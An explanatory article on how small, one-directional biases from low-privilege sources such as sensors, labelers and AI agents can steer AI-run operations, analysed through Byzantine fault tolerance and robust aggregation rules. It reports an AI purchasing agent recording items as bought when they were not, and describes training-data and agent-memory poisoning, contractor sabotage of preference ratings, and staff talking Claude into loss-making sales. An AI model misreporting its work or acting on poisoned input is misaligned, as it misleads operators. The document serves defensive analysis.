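# Small biased inputs from low-privilege sources in AI-run operations

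## Who feeds an AI-run operation, and why small biases matter

An AI-run operation is ongoing practical work, such as running a warehouse or a shop, in which an AI system makes the routine decisions and people and machines carry them out. The system cannot inspect the building directly, so it relies on reports, such as temperatures from sensors, grades from people who look at photographs, and messages that a lorry has arrived or that someone has finished a repair. Much of this information comes from people and devices with very little authority over the system. A few of them might still be able to steer it by reporting slightly wrong, always in the same direction, so small biases are a question of security as much as of statistics.

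*Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-run operation already in use in Amazon's warehouses. An AI agent (a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools) monitors conveyor equipment, compares live measurements with fixed thresholds and follows the company's written procedures to find the cause of a fault. At one warehouse it handled roughly 8,000 triggers, which led to 3,435 process alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets. Specialists who reviewed its steps found that it followed the procedures correctly. The remaining errors came from gaps in the procedures and from the quality of the incoming data. Nobody alleges that these errors involved sabotage, but as such agents get better at reasoning, bad inputs will probably cause a larger share of their errors.

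Smaller ventures hand more control to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports on Andon Labs, whose AI agents run shops and cafés with no human decision-maker. A lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics, and hired people do the physical work.

### Where the reports enter

Some reports shape the system before it starts work. An AI model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets using examples. The *gradient* is a list that gives, for each parameter, how much the model's error would change if that parameter moved a little. Training repeatedly shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the error. Each example contributes its own gradient, and training usually averages these gradients, so a wrong label shifts the model much as a wrong reading shifts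 an average temperature. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

For some behaviour, the right answer is hard to write down. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives ethical nuance and context as the typical difficulty. Developers then collect preference data by asking people to choose the better of two answers from the model. A *reward model* is a second model that learns from those choices to predict how highly people would rate a new answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method in its title as three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This method is now one of several stages in finishing a model. Another, newer stage rewards answers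 that a program can verify as correct.

A small bias among the people who choose between answers can survive all three steps. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these choices are usually described with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that people prefer one answer depend on the gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose that 45 honest people split evenly, on average, between a short answer and a long one, and that five others always pick the long one. The long answer's expected share rises from 50% to 55%, and the fitted gap rises from zero to ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.2. That gap is small, but the last step trains for a higher score, so it now favours the longer of two otherwise equal answers. How far training pushes towards length depends on the restraints that the developers have built into that step.

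Biased input can also enter through documents, which models learn from during training and agents fetch while they work. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a hostile document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later.

Once the system is running, its main inputs are sensor readings, confirmations that something has happened, and messages from customers and other agents. The people who supply these inputs can have a surprising amount of influence. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop for about a month. According to Anthropic, employees goaded it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. They persuaded it openly, so anyone reading the conversations or the accounts could have noticed, but a small, steady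 misreport is much harder to detect.

### The roles, and the word "Byzantine"

A *source* is any person, device or AI agent whose reports enter the operation. A *low-privilege source* can submit reports but cannot change the system's code, model or settings. Low-privilege sources include *labelers*, who grade examples for training, *validators*, who vouch for a sensor's readings, and *confirmers*, who report that an event happened. An AI agent can fill any of these roles.

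The operator may know very little about the people behind the reports, because low-privilege sources are often lightly vetted. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and document their training data, quotes Anthropic as saying that outside platforms engage and manage the data workers who select preferred answers. It also reports that, for an earlier Anthropic project, Bai and colleagues chose the most prolific of their qualified workers and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality.

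A *Byzantine source* may report anything, through a fault or by design, and may coordinate with others. This use of "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which presents the problem of unreliable computers as a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. The same three had introduced the problem earlier, without the name, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*.

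Much of the difficulty in the 1982 paper comes from traitors who tell different generals different things. An operation that collects every report in one place largely avoids this problem, but it must still meet the paper's other requirement, that a small number of traitors must not bring about a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues thought this requirement hard to formalise and did not try to define a bad plan. They relied on a robust way of combining the reports, such as a majority vote, and advised using several separate input devices wherever an input is important. A defender first has to settle how many traitors a method can withstand, usually written as f Byzantine sources out of n.

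### A cold store as the running example

Suppose a company uses an AI system to manage its refrigerated fruit and vegetable warehouses. Each hall has 25 temperature sensors, which technicians validate. Fifty labelers grade photographs of produce, and their grades train the model that judges quality. When a delivery arrives, five confirmers vote on whether it was sound, and the majority decides whether the system accepts it.

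Every honest sensor has some error. *Noise* is error that varies from one reading to the next and averages out. *Bias* is error that keeps the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, makes the same distinction but uses the terms random and systematic error. It defines systematic error as error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. The causes of systematic error may be unknown. The usual size of an honest sensor's noise is its standard deviation, σ, which is 0.5 °C for the sensors in the cold store.

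Suppose five of the 25 sensors read 0.5 °C too high, on top of their ordinary noise. If the system uses the mean (the simplest rule for combining reports, but not the safest), the result rises by 5 × 0.5 / 25 = 0.1 °C. The noise in the mean of one round, its standard error, is σ/√n = 0.5/√25, which is also 0.1 °C. In a single round, the shift is therefore no larger than the error the operator expects. After 100 independent rounds, the noise in the running average has fallen by a factor of √100 to 0.01 °C, but the shift is still 0.1 °C, which is ten times the noise.

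A tenth of a degree will not affect most lettuces. Automated procedures, however, tend to act at thresholds, as Amazon's agent does, and near a threshold that difference can change the outcome. Suppose that the system raises an alarm when the average passes 4 °C, that the hall's true temperature is a steady 3.95 °C, and that the noise is normally distributed.

| Rounds in the average | Noise in the average | False alarm, all sensors honest | False alarm, five sensors 0.5 °C high |
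|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 °C | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.05 °C | 16% | 84% |
| 25 | 0.02 °C | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 0.01 °C | almost never | almost always |

More data makes the system right if its sensors are unbiased, but reliably wrong if five of them are biased. If those five read low instead of high, the alarm would not sound when the hall was at 4.05 °C, which is the worse outcome for the stock.

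A single sensor that reads 20 °C high moves the mean by 0.8 °C, eight times as much as the five biased sensors together, but its reading is 40σ from its neighbours', so even a crude check on plausible values will reject it. A reading 0.5 °C high is only 1σ out. About 16% of unbiased readings are at least that far above the true temperature, so even in a hall with no biased sensors, about four will read that high in any round. No check on single readings can therefore pick out the biased ones. Only repeated high readings from the same sensors, week after week, might reveal the bias, and even those are ambiguous, because a sensor beside the loading door may read high when the air there is warmer.

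The operator's error estimate will not reveal the bias either. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the standard guide to stating uncertainty, says that an unrecognised systematic effect contributes to the error but cannot be included in the calculated uncertainty. The control room would show an uncertainty of 0.01 °C for a figure that is wrong by 0.1 °C, even with the uncertainty calculated correctly.

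The guide adds that random error in one measurement can become systematic error in another that takes the first as its input. If a technician calibrates a sensor from one noisy reading, the error in that reading carries into every later one. This matters for AI systems because the same can happen in training. If a labeler accidentally mislabels a photograph of an unusual variety of pear, and few other photographs show that variety, the model may learn the mistake and repeat it each time such a pear comes in.

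The same effect appears in votes. Lamport and colleagues observed that a few traitors can swing a majority only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that then "neither decision could be called bad". That is reasonable for a single battle, but a cold store takes in deliveries every day, and some are close calls. If five honest confirmers are each as likely to accept a doubtful delivery as to reject it, together they accept half of such deliveries. If one is replaced by somebody who always accepts, only two of the other four need to agree, and the acceptance rate rises to 11 in 16, or 69%. Each decision is still defensible on its own, but the supplier who benefits from all of them gains a great deal.

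### Malice, mistakes and shared habits

The arithmetic is the same whether a bias is deliberate or accidental. A bribed labeler who marks one grower's fruit up by half a grade has the same effect on the average as a labeler whose yellowish screen causes the same error. Honest mistakes can be as one-sided as fraud. A batch of sensors may leave the factory with the same offset, and the JCGM guide lists "personal bias in reading analogue instruments" among the ordinary sources of uncertainty. AI agents also make false confirmations without ill will. In a trial that Lichtenberg describes, a purchasing agent handling dozens of requests at once recorded items as bought when they were not, then ordered everything the night before the event.

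Shared habits are harder to see because the sources that share them agree. The labelers in the early Anthropic project all lived in the United States, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's education. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that a narrow or opaque choice of annotators risks amplifying bias in the models that learn from them. It cites an analysis by Chalkidis, which found that after 2022 the major developers virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were. If all 50 labelers in the cold store learned to grade from the same manual, and the manual's standard for bruised apples is too lenient, averaging their grades removes their individual mistakes but leaves the manual's error unchanged.

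AI raters may make the problem worse. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, reports that human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time and AI annotators more than 90%. It also found that the AI annotators agreed with people at least about as often as people agreed among themselves, and took this as a sign that the AI ratings reflect human preferences. That is a reasonable reading, but AI raters would also agree with one another often if they had picked up the same habits from similar training. Distinguishing the two explanations requires *ground-truth items*, cases whose correct answer is known independently.

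Whether a bias is deliberate or accidental matters for defence. A miscalibrated sensor stays miscalibrated while a technician examines it, but a dishonest source can behave well during the check, target close cases, or coordinate with other sources. A defence that holds against deliberate bias will usually catch accidental bias too, but it is much riskier to assume that a defence against accidental bias will catch deliberate bias.

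Whoever must secure the cold store, or judge whether it is secure, needs to know whether a few low-privilege sources can change important decisions while each stays within the range of honest noise, and what would prevent or expose this. The first step is to estimate how far each source can move the result and how many sources might be corrupt at once, since the choice of a rule for combining reports depends on both. The operator then tests the rule against small coordinated shifts and checks whether the assumptions behind its guarantees hold in the actual building. The next step is to protect each kind of input: labels and ratings, training data, sensors, and confirmations. Audits continue for as long as the operation runs, because a source that was honest at the last check may not be honest now.

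## Measuring what each source can move and how many may be corrupt

To start an assessment, the operator of the cold store lists every decision the AI system makes and traces each one back to the reports it relies on. One report often affects several decisions. For example, a temperature reading may set off an alarm today and help train a model that predicts spoilage next month.

For each source, the operator then asks how much a decision would change if that source alone changed its report. That change is the source's *influence*. It depends on how the system uses the report and very little on the source's rank.

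### The influence of one report

The statistician John Tukey proposed a simple way to draw influence, the *sensitivity curve*. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, define it as follows. Take a set of honest reports Y, add one more report z, apply the aggregation rule (the formula that turns many reports into one value) with and without z, and multiply the difference by N, the number of reports including z:

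SC(z) = N × [rule(Y with z) − rule(Y)]

For the mean, this equals z minus the average of the other reports, so the curve is a straight line that never levels off. A sensor that reads 0.5 °C above its 24 neighbours scores 0.5 and moves the mean by 0.5/25 = 0.02 °C. Schroth and colleagues extend the definition to several identical reports. Five such sensors together score 2.5 and move the mean by 0.1 °C, the same figure as before.

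The highest point of the curve, the gross-error sensitivity, is the largest effect a bad report can have on the result. It is infinite for the mean and finite for the median. The local-shift sensitivity measures how strongly the result reacts to a small change in a report, and the rejection point is the distance beyond which a report has no effect. Lowering the gross-error sensitivity makes the result noisier when every source is honest. For small biases, the middle of the curve, within one or two σ of the centre, matters most, because the curve can be flat far out, where wild readings fall, while a reading that is half a degree high still moves the result.

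The *influence function* is the limit of the same measure when a vanishingly small share of all reports, instead of one report among 25, takes the value z, and the change in the result is divided by that share. It describes how the rule behaves on a whole population of reports, so unlike the sensitivity curve, it doesn't depend on the particular reports in hand.

Trained models have their own version, which links one training example to one later answer. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

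I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the case the operator cares about, L is the model's error and ∇L is its gradient. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the error curves as the parameters move. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The example pushes the parameters in some direction, H⁻¹ turns that push into a movement (a long one where the error surface is flat, a short one where it is steep), and ∇L(z′) turns the movement into a change in the error on z′. The result estimates the effect of retraining without the example, so the operator doesn't have to retrain once for every example.

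The formula assumes that training stopped at a true minimum, where the error curves upwards in every direction, but this is usually not the case for neural networks. To see whether the scores are useful anyway, Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each property they chose, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, they trained one model with the examples that carry it and one without, and checked that only the first had learned it. The examples with high influence scores were relevant on average, but they did not always carry the property itself. High scores on a labeler's examples therefore justify only a closer look at that labeler.

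Sindlinger and colleagues also cite findings that leaving out one example at a time can miss the effect of a group and gives results that vary a lot with the randomness of training. Missing group effects is the more serious problem here, because five labelers who each nudge the pear grades might all look harmless individually.

The cold store's grading model is probably small enough to retrain many times. The operator retrains it 50 times, leaving out one labeler each time, and several more times on the full data to learn how much the grades vary by chance. Testing every group of five labelers would take more than two million runs, so the operator tests groups with something in common, such as an employment agency or a shift. A more direct test is to raise one group's grades by half a grade on a copy of the data, retrain, and count the decisions that change.

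Influence also depends on how many other reports address the same question. *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on a personal web page that ranked technology journalists at eating hot dogs, with the writer in first place. Everything on the page was false, yet leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. The speed suggests that they fetched the page while answering and had not learned it in training. Either way, hardly anyone else had written about the subject, so one page supplied most of the evidence. Similarly, the cold store may employ 50 labelers, but if only one grades quinces, that person sets the standard for them.

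### Where a minor role has great influence

A validator can move a result without falsifying any readings. Suppose a technician who is allowed to discard suspect readings throws out the five lowest of the 25 in every round. The remaining 20 are all genuine, but their mean is on average about 0.17 °C too high, which is more than the 0.1 °C shift that five biased sensors cause. An audit of the readings the system used would find nothing wrong, so the operator has to keep the discarded ones as well.

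Training data also has validators. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, describes contractors who review other contractors' work for signs of AI use. Their internal instructions are to avoid detection software, described there as unreliable, to judge the overall pattern of someone's work, and not to tell the person what aroused suspicion. These instructions are sensible for catching people who adapt, but they also give a reviewer wide discretion over whose ratings are kept. Cox reports no abuse of this discretion, but an assessor should rate such a reviewer's influence by all the ratings the reviewer can remove.

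Thresholds magnify influence in a different way. Suppose the grading model scores crates from 0 to 10 and the system accepts those that reach 6. A bias that adds 0.1 to every score changes the outcome only for crates whose unbiased score is between 5.9 and 6. If scores are spread evenly over the scale, that is 1% of crates. If half of all crates score between 5.5 and 6.5, it is about 5%. Scores often cluster near the pass mark like this, because a supplier who knows the mark has an incentive to send fruit that only just meets it.

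Operators can better measure the damage one source could do by replaying last year's records with that source's reports shifted by 1σ and counting the decisions that flip, giving more weight to expensive ones. The size of the shift in the score is a poor guide to the damage.

Such a replay will miss feedback loops, in which a system's output becomes part of its later input. Suppose the labelers see the model's suggested grade before giving their own, and lean towards it enough that nine tenths of any error in the model passes into the next week's training data. Five of the 50 labelers also add half a grade to everything. In the first week they raise the average by 5 × 0.5 / 50 = 0.05 of a grade. In the second week, 0.045 of that comes back through the model and the five add another 0.05. After t weeks the shift is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ), which is 0.33 of a grade after ten weeks and eventually approaches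 half a grade, ten times what a one-week test would have shown.

In general, if a source pushes by b in each round and a fraction a of the accumulated shift carries over, the shift settles at b/(1 − a). If all of it carries over, the shift grows for as long as the loop runs. The easiest remedy in this example is to hide the model's suggestion until the labeler has chosen a grade. This lowers a and does not require anyone to find the five.

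### Two limits on f

The next step is to choose f, the number of Byzantine sources to plan for out of n. The mathematical upper limit on f depends on who combines the reports.

Suppose first that a trusted server collects all the reports from 24 sensors, of which 12 read 3 °C and 12 read 5 °C. The hall could be at 3 °C with the second dozen corrupt, or at 5 °C with the first dozen corrupt. The server receives the same 24 numbers in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong by 1 °C or more in at least one of them. If the second dozen reads 50 °C instead, the error can exceed 20 °C. No rule that relies on the reports alone can therefore withstand corruption of half its sources. In statistical terms, the *breakdown point*, the share of Byzantine sources at which they can move the result without limit, is never above one half.

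Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, assume the same condition, f < n/2. In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train one model together, and each keeps its own data and sends only its updated parameters to a server. For the cold store, the condition allows at most 12 corrupt sensors out of 25, or 24 corrupt labelers out of 50.

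The argument fails if the server has information that did not come from the sources. One trustworthy thermometer would settle whether the hall is at 3 °C or 5 °C, and items with known answers provide a similar check on labelers. Chen and colleagues mention methods in which the server uses its own data sample to evaluate what the clients send, but note that such a sample is not always available because it may resemble the clients' private data.

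A stricter limit applies when there is no trusted server and the sources must agree among themselves. Suppose three AI agents control the cold store's compressors. Agent A announces "run" or "stop", and the agents check with one another before they act. All honest agents must do the same thing, and if A is honest they must do what A announced. B hears "run" from A, but C tells B that A said "stop". C may be lying, in which case B must run. Or A may be dishonest and have told B "run" and C "stop". B cannot distinguish these cases, so B must run in both. In the second case, C did hear "stop" from A and must stop by the same reasoning, so one dishonest agent has made the two honest agents do opposite things.

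Lamport and colleagues extend this result to larger groups. Suppose some method let 3f or fewer agents withstand f dishonest ones. Three agents could then use it by each acting out the parts of up to f members of the larger group. If one of the three were dishonest, at most f of the parts would be, so the method would still work and three agents would withstand one traitor. Since that is impossible, n must be at least 3f + 1. The paper warns readers to distrust informal arguments like this one and refers them to an earlier paper by Lamport and colleagues for a rigorous proof. It also proves that the same limit applies to approximate agreement, where generals need only attack within ten minutes of one another.

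Four agents can tolerate one liar with a simple procedure. Agent A announces a value, the other three tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority of the three values it has. If one of the three lies, each honest agent still has two true values. If A lies, all three have the same set of values and so reach the same decision. With 25 sources, at most f = 8 may be corrupt, compared with 12 when a trusted server combines the inputs.

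Unforgeable signatures remove the stricter limit, because C can no longer misquote A, and an agent that signs two contradictory announcements leaves proof that it did so. But a biased sensor can still sign a reading of 4.1 °C when the true temperature is 4.0 °C, so an operator who uses signatures still needs an honest majority of sensors.

### Accounts, people and tools

Both limits count independent sources, but the operator usually sees only accounts. Douceur proves in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant in a large computer network can always pose as several, except under unrealistic conditions. If each faulty participant can hold g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of faulty identities tolerates only a share φ/g of faulty participants. The cold store could in principle withstand 24 corrupt labelers, but only four if each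 of them runs six accounts.

Letting existing members vouch for new ones makes this worse. Douceur shows that if a system admits anyone whom q members vouch for, q dishonest members can bring in as many false identities as they like. If a labeling platform accepts new workers on a single referral, q is 1, so one dishonest worker is enough.

A company that hires labelers can avoid this by checking identities itself or paying a platform to do so. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, uses identity checks, biometric checks and screen monitoring. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about these practices in four European countries. Scale AI rejects the allegations and says contributors agree to the practices. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing. An operator who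 depends on such checks should at least plan for losing some of them.

Even if a perfect identity check shows that 50 different people hold the 50 accounts, many of them may get their answers from the same AI tool. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) rely on language models to produce text, and a 2025 report in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions. The share may be lower among people who grade photographs, since such help is most tempting for writing. But if a third of the cold store's labelers used the same tool, any bias in it would affect about 17 accounts at once, and a software update could change the answers from all 17 overnight.

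The operator should therefore count together all the sources that a single failure could corrupt. Seventeen labelers who share one tool count as 17 towards f, because a fault in that tool could corrupt all of their labels. A technician who alone validates 13 of the 25 sensors counts as 13, which already exceeds the limit of 12.

Carelessness can produce a bad majority without any coordination. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret the word "they", the researchers had to disregard 23 of 41 crowdworkers because they were so inattentive or inaccurate. This raised the cost per 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Careless workers count as Byzantine sources, and at 56% they exceed the limit of one half. They are less dangerous than 23 conspirators because random answers mostly cancel out, but they make a small conspiracy stronger. If five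 of the other 18 workers had coordinated, they would have faced 13 attentive, honest workers, instead of the 36 they would have faced if everyone had been attentive.

### What is known about insiders

There is some evidence that people inside these systems break the rules, and a little that some of them want to do harm. Cox spoke to three contractors who work on OpenAI's models, on projects that can include more than ten thousand people. Two of them said that people had lost their work for using AI, and one said that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught". Mercor, which employed two of the three, confirmed that it removes anyone it finds doing this. One dismissed contractor gave a fairly ordinary motive, having "needed a little boost" in joyless work. None of this is sabotage, but it means that contractors are relying on a shared tool and that AI output is returning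 to AI training labelled as human judgement.

A fourth contractor, who has worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst ones to sabotage the training. The contractor was unsure how much difference this made, since hundreds of other people were rating the same material. That doubt is reasonable for someone acting alone. Someone who always picks the worst answer also constantly disagrees with colleagues, so this kind of sabotage is much easier to detect than a slight bias.

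Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages so that programs that collect web pages for AI companies will pick it up (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, drawing on a report in The Register). The data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the project declares a wish "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and The Register's source said that its members work for major US AI companies. When Landymore wrote, it was still unclear how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could easily filter the material out.

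The claim about the members' employers comes only from that one source. The method needs no inside access, since anyone with a website can join. It also shows why counting accounts is misleading. A thousand participating sites would look like a thousand sources but would all pass on material from one project.

The two cases rule out planning for f = 0 on the grounds that nobody would bother. People with access have broken the rules for convenience, at least one says the aim was sabotage, and a group has publicly asked others to join in. But neither case shows insiders coordinating small biases or changing a model's behaviour, and Cox gives no rate of misconduct from which to calculate f.

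### The cost of a wrong estimate

Since nobody knows f, the operator has to plan with an estimate, f̂. Chen and colleagues worked out what happens when the estimate is wrong. They measure a rule by a number κ. A rule has robustness κ against f corrupt sources if, whichever f of the n reports are corrupt,

(result − honest mean)² ≤ κ × (variance of the honest reports)

A small κ is good. If f̂ is below the true f, there may be no κ that works, and the error can be as large as the corrupt sources like. A rule that discards the five highest and five lowest readings, for example, is helpless against a sixth sensor that reads 1,000 °C. If f̂ is at least f, the error stays bounded, but no rule built to withstand f̂ corrupt sources can have a κ below

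f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

and some rule comes within a constant factor of this, at most 84.

The cold store example shows where this error comes from. Suppose all 25 sensors are honest. Twenty read 3 °C, and the five beside the loading door read 5 °C because the air there is warmer. The mean is 3.4 °C. But a rule built to withstand five corrupt sensors must return exactly 3 °C, since the five by the door might be corrupt and the other 20 all agree. The rule is therefore wrong by 0.4 °C because it ignores five correct readings. The squared error is 0.16 and the variance of the readings is 0.64, a ratio of 0.25, which is what the formula gives for f̂ = 5, f = 0 and n = 25.

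Chen and colleagues then tested this in training. They divided 50,000 small photographs in ten categories among 16 clients and trained an image classifier with a rule that, for each parameter, drops the f̂ highest and f̂ lowest values and averages the rest. In half of the runs, four clients sent random numbers instead of honest updates. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. Guessing would score 10%.

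| Planned for (f̂) | No corrupt clients, similar data | No corrupt clients, very different data | Four corrupt clients, similar data | Four corrupt clients, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

Planning for three corrupt clients when there were four ruined the model. Planning for seven lowered performance by less than two points when the clients held similar data, but by about 11 points when *heterogeneity*, the real difference between honest sources, was high. Chen and colleagues conclude that an operator should never underestimate f, the number of corrupt clients, and should overestimate it as little as possible.

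That advice suits gross corruption better than slight bias. The corrupt clients in the experiment sent random noise, and a model that does no better than guessing is easy to notice. If they had instead sent values biased slightly in one direction, an estimate of three would probably have done much less visible harm. An estimate of four would not have removed the bias, because dropping extreme values does not remove biased values that lie among the honest ones.

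The operator can also try to reduce f itself. Suppose the cold store's sensors came from the factory in five batches of five, and the operator wants to tolerate two bad batches. That means planning for ten corrupt sensors, and if all ten are corrupt, the formula gives 10/5 = 2. With batches of two from different makers, two bad batches contain only four sensors, and the figure falls to 4/17, or about 0.24. The smallest worst-case error that any rule can achieve is proportional to the square root of this figure, so it falls to about a third of what it was.

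## Choosing a rule for combining reports

Once the operator of the cold store has an estimate of f, they can choose a formula for combining the reports into one value. Some reports are single numbers, such as temperatures. Others are *vectors*, or lists of numbers, such as the gradient computed from one labeler's photographs. A vector x has dimension d, the number of entries, and length ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A temperature has d = 1, while the gradient of a small image model can have d = 1,000,000. Most of the rules below come from research on training in which many computers, called workers, send gradients to one server. The rules work for any reports collected in one place.

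### Why no weighted average is safe

The mean adds the reports and divides by n. No rule is cheaper, and if every source is honest and the noise is normal, no unbiased rule is more precise. But Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that it can't withstand even one Byzantine source, and that giving the sources different weights doesn't help. Take any rule of the form

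result = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ

with fixed weights, none of them zero. Suppose that source n is Byzantine and that whoever controls it wants the result to be U. The source reports

xₙ = (U − λ₁x₁ − … − λₙ₋₁xₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and the result is exactly U. If 24 sensors read 4 °C and the last one reports −46 °C, the mean is 2 °C. Cutting a doubtful sensor's weight to a thousandth only means that its false reading has to be more extreme. A weight of zero would work, but then the operator has to know which sensor to distrust. The breakdown point of every weighted average is therefore zero.

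The proof assumes that a source can report any number. If reports must fall between 0 and 10, one of 50 labelers can move the mean grade by at most 0.2, and five can move it by at most 1. Limiting the range of reports is worthwhile under any rule, but small biases fit inside any sensible range.

### The median and the trimmed mean

The median is the middle report after sorting, the 13th of 25. For vectors, the *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each entry separately. The median tolerates any f below n/2, so up to 12 of 25 sensors, because with an honest majority the middle report always lies within the range of the honest ones. Its computing time grows in proportion to nd, like that of the mean. It is noisier than the mean when all sensors are honest, with a standard error of about 0.125 °C for one round, compared with 0.10 °C.

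The *trimmed mean*, which Chen and colleagues used in their experiment, leaves out the b highest and b lowest reports:

trimmed mean = (x₍b+1₎ + … + x₍n−b₎) / (n − 2b)

where x₍i₎ is the i-th smallest report. It tolerates f ≤ b, and b must be below n/2. Sorting makes it slightly more expensive than the median. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation* gives a short argument for its safety: the 2025 paper points out that a kept report above every honest one would have to be Byzantine, but there are at most b Byzantine reports, so the rule would already have dropped it among the b highest. Every report that the rule keeps is therefore within the honest range.

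Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Phocas*, add a limit on the error. If the honest reports are independent, with the same average and variance V, the expected squared error of the trimmed mean is at most

2(b + 1)(n − f) / (n − b − f)² × V

which is about 1.07V for five corrupt sensors out of 25 and b = 5. The limit also holds if the corruption affects different sources in different entries, as a faulty data link might cause, so long as no entry has more than f bad values. Rules that accept or reject whole vectors fail in that case, since every vector may be partly corrupt.

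The trimmed mean can be biased when the corrupted reports all err in the same direction. If five sensors read far too high, it drops them, but it also drops the five lowest honest readings, so the average of the rest is too warm. A similar bias probably explains why the trimmed mean converged to a bad model in one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, where six of 20 workers sent enormous reversed gradients. Their own rule, Phocas, averages the n − b values nearest to the trimmed mean, so it can drop all b from the same side. With Phocas, the model trained as if there had been no corruption. However, the proved limit for Phocas is weaker, at 10.4V for the same 25 sensors.

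### What five sensors can do to each rule

Suppose that 20 honest sensors have normal noise with σ = 0.5 °C, and that the other five may report anything. The mean has no bound. To find the effect on the median, treat the readings as a smooth distribution, 80% of it honest, and let Φ(x) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. If the five report absurdly high values, none of them lies below the median, so the honest readings must supply the whole lower half:

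0.8Φ(x) = 0.5

This gives Φ(x) = 0.625 and x ≈ 0.32. The median moves by about 0.32σ, or 0.16 °C, on average, and higher false readings can't move it any further.

Now suppose that the five have ordinary noise but read 1σ too high. Some of their readings do fall below the median, and the equation becomes

0.8Φ(x) + 0.2Φ(x − 1) = 0.5

with the solution x ≈ 0.18. The median moves by about 0.09 °C, and the mean by 0.10 °C. The same method gives the other figures in this table, where the trimmed mean drops five readings from each end.

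| How far the five sensors read high | Mean moves by | Trimmed mean moves by | Median moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 °C (0.5σ) | 0.05 °C | 0.05 °C | 0.05 °C |
| 0.5 °C (1σ) | 0.10 °C | 0.09 °C | 0.09 °C |
| 1 °C (2σ) | 0.20 °C | 0.16 °C | 0.15 °C |
| 20 °C (40σ) | 4.00 °C | 0.21 °C | 0.16 °C |
| Without limit | Without limit | 0.21 °C | 0.16 °C |

Robust rules limit the effect of large lies but barely reduce the effect of small ones, because they can only discount a report for being unusual, and a slightly biased report is not unusual. Φ is almost a straight line near its centre, so for a small shift δ the equation for the median reduces to 0.8x + 0.2(x − δ) = 0. The solution is x = 0.2δ, which is also how far the mean moves.

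Switching from the mean to the median does little to prevent false alarms at the 4 °C threshold. With the hall at 3.95 °C and five sensors reading 0.5 °C too high, averaging the medians from 25 rounds triggers a false alarm about 95% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the mean. Running both rules as a cross-check doesn't expose the bias either, because both results are about 0.1 °C too high and agree to within 0.01 °C. Detecting attacks that stay within the normal noise of honest sensors therefore requires separate tests.

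### Treating a vector as a single point

Coordinate-wise rules can return a combination that resembles none of the reports. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0). Other rules use the distances between whole vectors.

The *geometric median* is the point y that minimises the sum of distances to all the reports, ‖y − x₁‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖. For single numbers it is the ordinary median. In effect, every report pulls on y with the same force, however far away it is. The geometric median tolerates any f below n/2. For d > 1 there is usually no exact formula, so programs approximate it by repeatedly taking weighted averages in which distant reports count for less.

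The geometric median is vulnerable when corrupt reports all pull in the same direction, and unequal weights make this worse. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which studies training shared among a few hospitals, gives each source a weight in the geometric median. If an operator sets those weights by the amount of data, a source with more than half of the total weight can determine the result alone, even if it is one of 25 sources.

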